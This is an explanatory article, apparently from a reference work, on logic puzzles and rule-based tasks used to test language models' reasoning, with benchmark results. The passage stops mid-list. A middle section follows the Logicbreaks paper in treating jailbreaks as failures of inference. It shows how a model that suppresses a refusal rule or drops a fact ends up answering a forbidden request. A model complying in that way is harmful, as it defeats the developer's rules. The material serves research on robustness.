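# Formal logic and rule-based tasks as tests of reasoning and jailbreak robustness in language models

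## What are rule-based tasks, and why test language models with them?

A rule-based task is a problem whose answer follows entirely from the rules and facts it states, so a short computer program can solve it. Examples include logic puzzles, games with fixed rules, and deriving conclusions from if-then statements. Researchers give these tasks to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to measure how well the models reason, and others use small, exact sets of rules to study why a user can talk a model out of following a plain instruction.

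### Models and their instructions

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to give useful answers to users' requests. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which refines a numerical representation of it. Within a layer, attention sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the next step. In "the cat chased the mouse because it was hungry", attention lets "cat" influence how the model processes "it". In a rule-based task, attention has to connect a rule near the top of the text with a fact much further down.

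A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought by default, usually through rewards for correct final answers. The extra text takes computing time, but it lets the model handle a problem in steps.

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a shoe shop that wants its customer-service model to decline questions unrelated to its products. The shop can write this rule in the system prompt. But the model receives the rule as text, much like the customer's messages, and only its training makes it give the rule priority over those messages.

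### Three small examples

Most of the theory deals with if-then tasks. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) gives an example in which Bob is big and round, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. It follows that Bob is green, because he is big and therefore rough. Under another rule, people are kind if they are young and round, but nothing establishes that Bob is young, so the statement that he is kind counts as false.

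Logicians would write each statement here as a letter, with A for "Bob is big", B for "Bob is rough" and C for "Bob is green". Each letter stands for a proposition, a statement that is either true or false. The rules are then "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". Both are Horn rules, which have one or more conditions joined by "and", a single conclusion, and no "or" or "not". The standard way to find everything that follows from the facts and rules is forward chaining, which applies every applicable rule to the known facts, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

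Solving a logic puzzle can require making an assumption and dropping it when it leads to a contradiction. For example, suppose everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and Anna says that she and Ben are both knaves. If Anna were a knight, her statement would be true, which would make her a knave. So she must be a knave, and because her statement is therefore false, Ben must be a knight.

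In one game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player should take one stone, which leaves three. Whether the opponent then takes one or two, the first player can take the rest. A program can compute this best move and check whether each move is legal. A model that removes three stones at once has broken a rule, even if it goes on to win.

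### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

The Bob example comes from Clark and colleagues, who called their models RuleTaker. They shared a goal with John McCarthy, who in 1959 proposed an "Advice Taker", a machine that would reason from knowledge people had given it explicitly. The difficulty ever since had been putting that knowledge into a formal notation. Clark and colleagues asked whether a transformer could reason directly over English sentences instead.

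To produce many problems with known answers, a program first drew up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random, ran forward chaining to find everything that followed from them, and discarded any set that contradicted itself. It then picked true and false statements as questions, recorded how many steps of inference each one needed, and finally turned the logic into English with simple sentence templates. Each of the five datasets held 100,000 questions. Half of the material also used "not", which goes beyond Horn rules.

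The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer that is tiny by present standards, to label each question true or false. It reached 99% accuracy on sets of facts and rules that it had not seen in training. But a model trained only on chains of up to two steps scored 71.1% on three-step questions and 37.2% on five-step ones, the latter below the 50% expected from guessing. When the training data included three-step chains, the same kind of model scored 97.6% at five steps. Slightly longer chains in training were therefore enough for the model to generalize to longer ones, at least up to the lengths tested.

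Clark and colleagues left open whether that method counts as reasoning, and one of their checks shows why. They took questions that the model had correctly labelled true and deleted a sentence on which the proof depended, which should have changed the answer to false. The model changed its answer in 81% of cases and kept answering true in the rest, while a conventional theorem prover would get 100% right.

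When a system outputs only "true" or "false", it is hard to find out what went wrong. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) therefore trained a larger transformer to write out the proof as well. One version produced the answer and the whole proof together. The other produced a single conclusion, one rule application away from the known facts. A program added that conclusion to the text and ran the model again, repeating this until the model output "None". This is forward chaining with a transformer in place of the logic program, and it looks much like the chains of thought that came later.

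For questions that needed five steps, the version that wrote everything at once gave the right answer 99.3% of the time but a fully correct proof only 86.4% of the time. Although one wrong link made the whole proof count as a failure, some of the right answers evidently came without the right derivation, and a test that checks only answers would have missed this.

### What a generated test offers

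This method has since become routine. *RLVE* (2025) builds each task from a question template, a generator that fills it in, a verifier that grades the answer, and a whole number that sets the difficulty. In a sorting task, a higher number means a longer list. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 generators with matching verifiers, covering logic, puzzles, games, algebra and geometry.

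Rule-based tasks are easier to grade than free-form answers because a program can apply the same standard every time, at almost no cost and without a human judge. A program can also generate new problems, which helps because a fixed set of questions tends to leak onto the internet and from there into the training data of later models. Experimenters control the generator, so they can change one thing at a time. Stojanovski and colleagues separate the settings that make a problem harder from those that alter only its presentation, such as the names of variables. If changing the names lowers a model's score, the drop can't be due to harder logic.

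Two of these advantages have limits. First, a difficulty setting does not measure how hard a problem is for a model. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for conclusions that hold unless a stronger counter-argument defeats them, describes its fifteen levels as increasing structural richness, not calibrated difficulty, so level ten may be no harder than level eight for a given model. Second, the length of a chain can mislead because a rule set can be hard in other ways. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) constructed deliberately hard rule sets in RuleTaker's own language by starting from random instances of 3SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

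Fresh instances rule out a memorised answer, but a model may still have practised on similar puzzles. Developers now use the same generators to train models through reinforcement learning, in which the verifier determines the reward. The supply of generators keeps growing, and *TRON* (2026) offers 520 generated environments just for reasoning about images. A model that has never seen a particular knights-and-knaves puzzle may still have trained on a hundred thousand others from the same program. A high score then shows that it has learned that family of puzzles, but is much weaker evidence of how it would do on a family it has never trained on.

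### What it costs

This control makes the tests less realistic, because it removes much of what makes ordinary requests difficult. People ask chatbots about a lease or a rash, leave out many relevant facts, and expect the model to fill them in from general knowledge. Some datasets built before RuleTaker used more realistic questions. One pairs the statement that sunscreen with a higher protection factor protects the skin for longer with a question about which of two people will be better off. Clark and colleagues grant that such questions are more realistic, but point out that answering them also takes background knowledge and a grasp of varied language. When a model gets one wrong, researchers cannot easily tell whether the error came from its reasoning, its background knowledge or its understanding of the language.

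Clark and colleagues made a first test of how well models trained on template sentences handle looser wording. They paid crowdworkers to reword the facts and rules freely, so that "Alan is blue" might become "Alan often feels rather blue." The best model trained only on the template sentences dropped to 66.6% accuracy. It still scored 85.8% on questions whose answer was stated in the text, but only 25.4% on those that needed four steps. After training that included reworded examples, accuracy rose to 98.8%. The first model may have had the skill and lacked only the vocabulary, or part of its skill may have been recognising templates. Either way, its near-perfect score on clean rules was a poor predictor of its score on slightly messier ones, and even those were paraphrases of tidy logic, far from real conversation.

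A model can also learn biases from the generator that produced its training data. The same study tested the trained models on hand-written rules about electrical circuits. On the most complex set, the model trained on the deepest chains scored 76.7%, while one trained on single-step chains scored 97.5%. The researchers traced most of the failures to a type of question the generator had almost never produced.

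### Jailbreaks as broken rules

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break a rule it was trained or told to keep. Training a model to keep a rule is rather different from telling it to.

Some rules come from safety training. Developers reward a model for refusing, say, to help with weapons, and over many examples refusing becomes part of its behaviour. The rule is then a tendency spread across the model's weights, with vague boundaries, and whether an answer violates it is often a matter of opinion. Other rules are written in the prompt, like the shoe shop's. A developer can read such a rule, change it quickly and, if it is worded precisely enough, have a program check whether the model followed it. Mu and colleagues observe that most earlier tests of resistance to manipulation dealt with trained guidelines, and that grading them required either costly human review or unreliable automatic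 checks. Their own benchmark and most of the formal work use rules stated in the prompt, so the results may not hold for trained rules.

A rule in a prompt can be treated as a logical rule. The shop's instruction amounts to "if the question is not about our products, then decline". When a customer asks for help with a tax return, the condition holds, so the model should conclude "decline", just as it should conclude that Bob is green. If further text from the customer leads the model to fill in the tax return instead, it has failed to make that inference, and researchers can look for the step where it failed. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea by defining rule-following exactly in terms of Horn rules.

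Xue and colleagues' paper, first released in 2024, and the 2023 benchmark by Mu and colleagues connected the RuleTaker line of work with research on jailbreaks. Jailbreak researchers had already described jailbreaks as subverted rules, but according to Xue and colleagues, they lacked a solid theory of when and how the subversion succeeds. Xue and colleagues also say that their own theory makes no definitive claims about large language models.

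In a logic task, the text supplies the facts. It states that Bob is big, for example, and the model only has to use that fact. In a conversation, the model must first decide whether a rule's condition holds, such as whether a question about foot pain counts as a question about shoes. A model can apply its rule correctly and still answer a request it should have declined, because it did not recognise that the request met the condition. The logic of if-then rules covers only what should happen after that judgement. For rules such as "do not help anyone cause harm", the judgement may well be the harder part.

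## What does it mean, exactly, for a model to follow rules?

Xue and colleagues use forward chaining as the standard for what a model should conclude once it has determined which conditions hold in a conversation. On their definition, a model follows its rules if it goes through exactly the same sequence of conclusions as forward chaining, and any difference counts as breaking them.

### One step of inference

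Their worked example comes from the video game Minecraft, in which players craft items from other items. A player has a sheep and a log. A sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together make a fishing rod. Let A stand for the sheep, B for wool, C for string, D for the log, E for the stick and F for the fishing rod, where each letter means "I have this item or can make it". The facts are then A and D, and the rules are:

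A → B,  B → C,  D → E,  C ∧ E → F

The arrow reads "then" and the symbol ∧ reads "and". The set of propositions held true at a given step is the proof state, which here starts as {A, D}. One step of forward chaining is a function called Apply. It takes a proof state s and returns s together with the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all lie in s:

Apply(s) = s ∪ {R : some rule "if P₁ and … and Pₖ, then R" has all of P₁, …, Pₖ in s}

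Three applications produce everything the player can make:

{A, D} → {A, B, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E, F}

In the first step, the sheep gives wool and the log gives a stick. String can't be derived yet, because Apply uses only the state it started from, which didn't include wool. A fourth application would add nothing, so the inference stops. It always stops eventually, because every earlier step adds at least one proposition and there are only finitely many. The rules don't need an order, because Apply uses all the applicable ones at once.

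The logic simplifies the game a little by keeping every proposition that enters the proof state, even though a player who makes the rod uses up the string and the stick. Xue and colleagues also write each state as a row of zeros and ones, so {A, D} becomes 100100. A small transformer can compute Apply on states in this form.

### Three ways to go wrong

A model that reasons step by step produces its own sequence of proof states. Xue and colleagues define three properties that the sequence should have:

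- It is monotone if every proposition in one state is also in the next. When this fails, the model has lost a fact.
- It is maximal if, whenever a rule's conditions all lie in one state, its conclusion lies in the next. When this fails, the model has suppressed a rule.
- It is sound if every proposition in a state was either in the state before or is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were. When this fails, the model has drawn an unsupported conclusion.

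Each property can fail while the other two hold, as these runs of the crafting example show:

| Run | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | A, D | A, B, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Lost fact | A, D | A, B, D, E | B, C, D, E | B, C, D, E, F |
| Suppressed rule | A, D | A, B, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Unsupported conclusion | A, D | A, B, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, E, F |

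In the second run, the sheep disappears at step 2, but it has already yielded wool, so the player still gets a fishing rod. In the run with the suppressed rule, the model never turns the log into a stick, so it never reaches the rod, even though it ignored only that one rule. In the last run, the model lists the rod at step 1, before there is any string. No rule justifies the rod at that point, even though the final list is correct.

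Xue and colleagues prove that a sequence is monotone, maximal, and sound exactly when repeated use of Apply produces it. Any sequence that Apply produces has all three properties, because Apply keeps everything in s, adds the conclusion of every applicable rule, and adds nothing else. For the other direction, take any step from a state s to the next state s′ in a sequence with all three properties. The state s′ contains everything in s because the sequence is monotone, the conclusion of every applicable rule because it is maximal, and nothing else because it is sound. So s′ equals Apply(s), and since the sequence starts from the given facts, it matches forward chaining at every step.

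The proof is short because the three properties are more or less the parts of Apply's definition. It guarantees that the list is complete, so any model that departs from forward chaining has lost a fact, suppressed a rule or drawn an unsupported conclusion. It may well have done several of these at once. Xue and colleagues' example of unsoundness, a jump from {A, D} to {F}, also loses both facts and suppresses two rules. If a model that has made no mistake so far drops the wool, it both loses a fact and suppresses the rule A → B, which should have produced the wool again because the sheep is still there.

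The definition is also stricter than common sense because it requires a model to apply every applicable rule at each step. The version of ProofWriter that wrote a single conclusion at a time would add the wool first and the stick later. It would end with the right set, but under the definition it would suppress D → E in the first step. Language models usually write out their reasoning one item at a time too, so when Xue and colleagues test them for suppressed rules, they check only whether the output omits something it should contain.

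### A refusal as an inference

DebugML, the researchers' blog, gives an example of a safety instruction in this form. If the user is not an administrator and asks about a certain dangerous subject, the model should refuse to answer. Let K stand for "the user asks about the dangerous subject", N for "the user is not an administrator" and R for "the model refuses". The rule is K ∧ N → R, and when both conditions hold, Apply takes {K, N} to {K, N, R}.

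If the model complies instead, the simplest description is that its next state is still {K, N}. It keeps both facts and invents none, but it omits the conclusion of a rule whose conditions hold. This violates maximality, so the rule has been suppressed.

A model can also comply with the request because it loses a fact. Suppose the model needs a step to classify the request, with M for "the message asks for the combination of the office safe" and an extra rule M → K. The correct run goes from {M, N} to {M, N, K} and then to {M, N, K, R}. If N drops out in the first step, the state becomes {M, K}, and from there no rule leads to a refusal. The user gets the combination even though the model makes no error in the second step. The reply alone doesn't show whether a fact was lost or a rule was suppressed, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the intermediate states.

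A model could also draw an unsupported conclusion. Let C stand for "the model gives the answer". If the model reaches {K, N, R, C}, it has applied the refusal rule correctly but added C without any basis. The corresponding reply would open with a refusal and then answer the question anyway.

### What Horn rules leave out

The state {K, N, R, C} includes both refusing (R) and answering (C). These exclude each other, but Horn rules of the kind used here can't express that, because they only add conclusions and a prohibition such as "never do both" has no conclusion to add. Xue and colleagues describe a standard workaround, a special proposition that stands for "false". With the rule R ∧ C → false, forward chaining can detect the conflict, but it doesn't determine which of the two to drop.

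A developer can often reword a prohibition as a trigger, for instance by replacing "never reveal the combination" with "if the user asks for the combination, refuse". The two rules are not equivalent, because a model could reveal the combination in the middle of a story without the user having asked for it, which would break the first rule but not the second.

Propositional rules also cannot express "all" or "some", so an instruction such as "all salaries are confidential" needs a separate rule for each employee. This is tedious but possible when the list of names is fixed. Maher does it for two named birds in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, turning five general rules into nine specific ones. The method fails when the list is open-ended. For example, forward chaining on the rule that every person's mother is a person would keep producing new people forever. Xue and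 colleagues give this as the reason Apply does not extend easily to such rules.

Exceptions cause a deeper problem, because in Horn logic adding a fact never removes a conclusion. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) calls a set of facts and rules with this property a monotonic theory. This sense of "monotonic" differs slightly from the one used above by Xue and colleagues, who compare successive states within one chain of inference rather than the conclusions before and after new facts are added.

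People constantly reason non-monotonically in this second sense. A doctor drops a diagnosis when a test comes back negative. If the user in the refusal example logs in as an administrator halfway through the conversation, the model should stop refusing. But N and R were both in the proof state, and under the definition a model that removes them has lost two facts. A researcher can avoid this by treating the new message as a new problem with its own list of facts, but must then decide, outside the logic, which of the old facts to keep. That decision is the one that matters in a jailbreak, because the model will withdraw its refusal both for a real administrator and for a user who has falsely convinced it that they are one, and the second withdrawal is a mistake.

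### Rules that override other rules

Defeasible logic uses rules that hold unless something stronger defeats them. Kazemi and colleagues define a defeasible theory as a set of facts, a set of rules that may contradict each other, and an order of priority between pairs of rules. In their example, Tweety is a penguin, penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly. These rules imply both that Tweety flies and that he doesn't. Since the rule about penguins outranks the one about birds, the correct conclusion is that he doesn't fly.

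When two rules conflict, the reasoner can apply the higher-priority rule once it has established that rule's conditions, without checking the other rule. To apply the lower-priority rule, it must also check that the higher-priority rule's conditions cannot be established. In one of the dataset's board-game problems, a frog has $81, more than the $51 that a dog and a lion have between them, so under one rule it builds a power plant near a cat's fields. Under a higher-priority rule, anyone who attacks those fields does not build there. Nothing establishes that the frog attacks the fields, so the lower-priority rule applies and the frog builds the plant.

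Kazemi and colleagues generated thousands of these problems and varied how often rules clashed. Every model they tested did worse as conflicts became more common. BERT, a small transformer they trained on the task, did better than chance when conflicts were absent or rare, but fell to roughly chance when half or more of the inference steps could involve one. PaLM, a large Google model given only a few worked examples, generally picked out the relevant rules but resolved the conflicts between them badly. These systems are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison with monotonic tasks is still informative, because trained models of the same period were close to perfect on long chains of rules that never clashed. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) later included a harder version with longer chains, in which the question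 explains what it means for one rule to outrank another.

A model needs an order of priority when a user contradicts a developer. Suppose the shoe shop's system prompt contains "if a question is not about our products, decline", and a customer writes "if I ask about taxes, answer". Both are if-then rules, and both apply when the customer asks about taxes. Apply does not depend on who wrote a rule, so it would add both "decline" and "answer", and a model that ignored the customer's rule would violate maximality. Xue and colleagues avoid this result by fixing the rules in advance and treating anything an attacker adds as interference with those rules. This is reasonable when the added text is gibberish, but less so when it is an instruction, since most of what users write to chatbots is instructions that the model ought to follow.

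If the developer's rule outranks the customer's, the conflict disappears and the model declines. But the outcome depends on how the rules are ranked. Kazemi and colleagues mention the credibility of the source and recency, with newer information winning, as possible bases. Recency would give the wrong result in a conversation, because the user always writes after the developer. Without a ranking, the model would have no grounds either to decline or to answer, because two contradictory rules of equal standing block each other in the logic that Maher describes.

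Maher's logic also includes defeaters, rules that can block a conclusion but never establish one. His example is that a heavy animal might not be able to fly. Heaviness is a reason not to conclude that the animal flies, but it doesn't prove that the animal doesn't. An instruction like "be careful with medical questions" works similarly, since it removes the usual presumption in favour of answering but leaves open what the model should do instead.

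In the harder of the two kinds of conflict, which is also the usual one for a chatbot, a customer makes a legitimate request that a developer's rule might forbid. The customer's request has lower priority, so the model may follow it only after checking that the rule's conditions don't hold. A model that skips this check will break the developer's rules, and one that assumes the conditions always hold will refuse harmless requests.

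Recent evidence suggests that models still often get this sort of reasoning wrong. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on conversations that revealed one new fact at a time, with invented words in place of real things so that the models could not rely on memory. In some conversations, sources of different rank contradicted each other. On problems with default rules, which include these conflicts, GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning correctly judged whether a conclusion still held 64.3% of the time in the easy set and 55.1% in the hard one. Nearly all the models accepted evidence for their current conclusion more readily than evidence against it. Several correctly labelled a new fact as weakening a conclusion but kept the conclusion. These results bear on jailbreaks only indirectly, because the problems stated how the sources ranked, whereas a chatbot has to rely on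 its training to rank developer over user.

Ranking the rules does not settle every conflict, because a conclusion may rest on a chain of several rules. One convention compares two chains by the last rule in each, and another compares them by the weakest. *ArgGYM* tests models under both. Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model, fully solved 51.1% of the tasks under the last-rule convention and 27.2% under the weakest-rule convention. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved 45.0% of the whole benchmark. Some of the benchmark's tasks involve much more than resolving a conflict, and partly correct answers get no credit, so the figures don't isolate the effect of priorities. The gap between the two conventions is still large, and only the weakest-rule convention requires a model to keep track of the whole chain.

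### Inference without search

Despite these gaps, Horn logic is convenient because a reasoner never has to guess. Every conclusion that forward chaining adds is correct and stays correct, so the reasoner never has to undo a step. The amount of computation grows modestly with the number of rules.

Most logic puzzles, by contrast, require trial and error. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) turned 3SAT, the satisfiability problem behind the deliberately hard rule sets mentioned earlier, into a puzzle about ordering food for a group. Ada, for example, is satisfied if the group orders pie, skips the burger or skips the ravioli. Everyone else has a similar list, and the task is to find an order that satisfies everyone or show that none exists. Ada's list doesn't force any single decision, so a solver has to try something, work out the consequences,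 and back up when someone can't be satisfied. With 10 dishes there are 1,024 possible orders, with 20 there are more than a million, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. The knights-and-knaves puzzle needs the same procedure on a smaller scale.

Hazra and colleagues tested both kinds of problem. The food puzzles are hardest at about 4.3 people per dish. An order that works almost always exists when there are far fewer people and almost never exists when there are far more, and a conventional solver settles either case faster. Near that ratio, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a correct order only about 10% of the time. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, did far better but also lost accuracy there. R1 was nearly perfect on Horn satisfiability, which Xue and colleagues prove equivalent to the inference problem that Apply solves. The scores are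 out of date, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the puzzles had at most ten dishes, but the difference between the two problems is mathematical and does not depend on the model.

A program can still apply rules without search when they have exceptions and priorities. Maher proves that a program can find every conclusion of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to the theory's size. This is possible because two conflicting rules block each other when neither has priority, so the program never has to explore a choice between them. In default logic, an older system for the same kind of reasoning, either rule may apply, so a reasoner has to consider what follows in each case, and the problem becomes intractable even for quite simple rules.

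The theory of rule-breaking therefore involves an easier kind of logic than most puzzle tests, even with priorities added in Maher's way. When a model gives a customer tax advice against the shop's instructions, it has missed an inference that takes one step and no guessing. A model that scores well on hard constraint puzzles could still make this mistake, and a poor score would not explain it.

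## How well do models solve logic puzzles and rule-based games?

Current models solve nearly all of the standard logic puzzles that earlier models still failed in early 2025. They do much worse on newer puzzles with many more interacting possibilities, though they improve when they can write a program to search for the solution. Results on puzzles that take hundreds of moves are harder to interpret, because most come from older models and a single wrong move invalidates the whole solution.

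### Logic-grid puzzles

A logic-grid puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in several ways, and gives clues from which a solver can work out who lives where. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, built a test out of 1,000 of them. In their small example, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. The clues are:

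- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Since the cook lives to the left of the milk drinker, the milk drinker can't be in the first house. The last clue rules out the second, so Eric and his milk are in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold isn't in the first house, so he is the cook. That leaves Peter in the first house with the tea. The photographer doesn't live there, so Peter is the gardener and Eric is the photographer.

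To generate a puzzle, a program fills in a grid at random and lists every true clue about it of certain standard types. It then deletes clues one at a time, while a solver checks that the remaining clues still allow only the original grid. It stops when deleting any remaining clue would allow a second solution.

Lin and colleagues measure a puzzle's difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of possible arrangements. With n houses, each attribute can be distributed in n! ways, so m attributes allow (n!)^m arrangements. The example above has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, four houses with five attributes have 7,962,624, and six houses with six attributes have about 140 quadrillion. But a large puzzle can be easy if its clues are informative, so the second measure counts conflicts, the points at which a conventional solver reaches a contradiction and must undo an assumption. A puzzle with no conflicts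 can usually be solved by forward chaining, like the example, while one with many conflicts needs trial and error.

A model gets credit only if every cell of the grid is right. These were the scores in early 2025:

| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 19.6% |
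| 1 million to 10 billion | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Over 10 billion | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The first two are reasoning models, and o1 had a slight advantage because its figures are the best of three runs. Overall, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles, against 36.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Size alone did little to help models that didn't reason at length. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, solved none of the biggest puzzles.

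Given 128 tries per puzzle, GPT-4o found the correct grid at least once for 69.1% of the puzzles, but someone still had to pick it out. When Lin and colleagues chose by majority vote among 32 tries, the score rose only to 38.0%, from 31.7% for a single try. Asking the model to check its own answer added about one point, and asking a second time lost most of that gain.

Longer reasoning worked better. An early version of o1 wrote about 5,300 tokens (words or fragments of words) of hidden reasoning per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o. It wrote about 400 more tokens for each solver conflict, until the count levelled off at around 20 conflicts. Lin and colleagues called the falling scores the "curse of complexity" and took them as a sign of inherent constraints in language models' reasoning.

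Newer results contradict that conclusion, at least for puzzles of these sizes. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 200 ZebraLogic puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them, GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 98.5%. A fifth of the puzzles in the original set have more than 10 billion possible arrangements each. If the 200 puzzles were a representative sample, even the weakest of the three models solved over 90% of the puzzles that large.

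The same three models also scored between 97% and 98% on 200 puzzles from SATBench, which Wei, Wu and colleagues released in 2025. Its generator turns a logical formula of the same general kind as in the food-ordering puzzles into a story, and a solver determines whether all the conditions can hold together. Puzzles with no solution are particularly demanding because proving that none exists means ruling out every possibility, whereas one example is enough to prove that a solution exists. None of the models scored below 99.5% on TruthQuest, a set of puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

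Near-perfect scores don't show which model is better, and they may partly reflect training on similar generated puzzles. Lower scores can be misleading too. The three models still score only about 85% on FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems written by people, but Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found 42.5% of its logical translations incorrect. Some of the models' apparent mistakes are therefore probably errors in the answer key.

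### Puzzles that start as prose

ZebraLogic and SATBench, like RuleTaker before them, start with a formal structure and put it into words. The solver never has to decide how to represent the problem, because a neat representation existed before the text did. Zhang and colleagues start with text instead. Undergraduates who had studied logic wrote 228 short problems in Chinese, and AI agents then made them longer and harder, for example by adding branches, irrelevant details that look decisive, and several names for the same thing.

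Two other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, separately translated each finished problem into formal constraints, and conventional solvers computed the answers. A human expert, assisted by AI, then checked both translations against the problem's text. Because the agents writing the problems don't work out the answers, they can create problems that their own models can't solve.

The easier part of the benchmark, HyperLogic-Base, has 195 problems. Each has about 3,300 Chinese characters of background and an average of 4.7 questions, and a model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every question correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 77.6% of the problems and Claude Opus 5 solved 74.2%. Five other models solved between 44.6% and 57.9%. On the students' original short problems, all seven models scored between 83.9% and 89.8%.

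The all-or-nothing scoring accounts for part of the drop. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the individual questions correctly, and in 70% of the problems it failed, only one answer was wrong. Most of the other models got many more individual questions wrong. GLM-5.3, for example, is nearly perfect on ZebraLogic but answered only 67.2% of the individual questions correctly here.

Many questions ask for every case that the rules allow, and 50% to 64% of each model's errors were omissions of valid cases or additions of invalid ones. For six of the seven models, omissions were at least twice as common as additions. Misread rules or conditions made up 12% to 26% of the errors. Another language model sorted the errors into these categories, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that the models were much better at interpreting the rules than at keeping track of the possible cases.

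Jailbreak research adds a difficulty to pure logic, because the model must also recognise whether a rule's condition applies. HyperLogic provides some relevant evidence, since models usually interpreted its rules correctly, even in long and deliberately confusing prose. But its problems were designed to have definite answers, whereas a user who disguises a request wants to make it unclear whether a rule applies.

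The ranking of the models also deserves some caution because the top two produced the translations behind the answer key. If one of them misreads a sentence the same way when translating it and when answering, its wrong answer could be marked correct. Experts check for such errors even where both translations agree, and they probably catch most of them, but a key from two unrelated systems would settle whether the ranking is affected.

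Zhang and colleagues designed the 100 longer problems in HyperLogic-Hard so that a solver cannot list all the possibilities in its written reasoning or split a problem into independent parts. No model got more than 16% of them right when answering directly.

### What the written reasoning contains

On the Base problems, a longer chain of thought did not always lead to a better answer. GLM-5.3 typically wrote 52,700 tokens per problem and Claude Opus 5 wrote 16,100, yet Claude Opus 5 solved far more. In 99 of 585 runs, GLM-5.3 reached its limit of about 131,000 tokens without producing a usable answer. However, on the hardest third of the problems, Claude Opus 5 wrote much more when it was right, with a median of 73,400 tokens for correct answers and 9,500 for wrong ones.

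Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of the text that models write while solving puzzles. They gave models 21 kinds of grid puzzle, with five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels. GPT-5 solved 83.8% at the trivial level, 69.5% at the level that is easy for people, 58.1% at the normal level and 5.7% (six of 105 puzzles) at the hard level. Kimi K2 wrote about three times as much as GPT-5 on the hard puzzles and solved one. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform.

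To examine the reasoning more closely, the researchers turned it into graphs. A language model extracts claims from the text, such as "the cell in row 3 and column 4 is 9" in a Sudoku, and a program checks each one against the puzzle. A second language model draws an arrow from each claim to any claims the reasoner derived from it. The graph shows which claims led to the solution and which did not.

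To summarise a graph in one number, the researchers imagine a quantity flowing through it. Each starting claim receives an equal share. The flow then follows the arrows and divides equally wherever a claim leads to several others. The efficiency η measures how concentrated this flow is:

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

Here V is the number of claims in the graph, C is the number needed to state the solution, and H is the entropy of the flow, which is low when most of the flow passes through a few claims. η is 0 when the flow spreads evenly over all the claims (H = log V) and 1 when it is only as spread out as the solution requires (H = log C). For example, if the graph has 100 claims, the solution needs 10, and the flow is as spread out as if it covered 20 claims evenly, η is about 0.7.

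Across the solved puzzles, efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). Extra tokens went mainly into checking, and the ratio of checking to solving rose with length (correlation 0.53). Efficient reasoning also tended to contain fewer false claims (a moderate correlation of 0.33). On one puzzle, which involves placing tents next to trees, failed attempts were less than half as efficient as successful ones.

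The method needs access to a model's full reasoning, which developers of closed models usually withhold, so Berdoz and colleagues could not make graphs for GPT-5. When they checked 200 of the extracted inferences by hand, 75.5% were completely correct, so the graphs can reveal broad patterns, but individual arrows are unreliable. The correlations don't establish that unfocused reasoning causes failure, since a model's reasoning will also lose focus when it is already stuck.

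### Puzzles that need many correct moves

A grid puzzle has a short answer, even if finding it takes a lot of work. In other puzzles, the answer is a long list of moves. The best known of these is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks ordered by size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. Five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

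The Tower of Hanoi became the centre of a public dispute in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on it and three other puzzles:

- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
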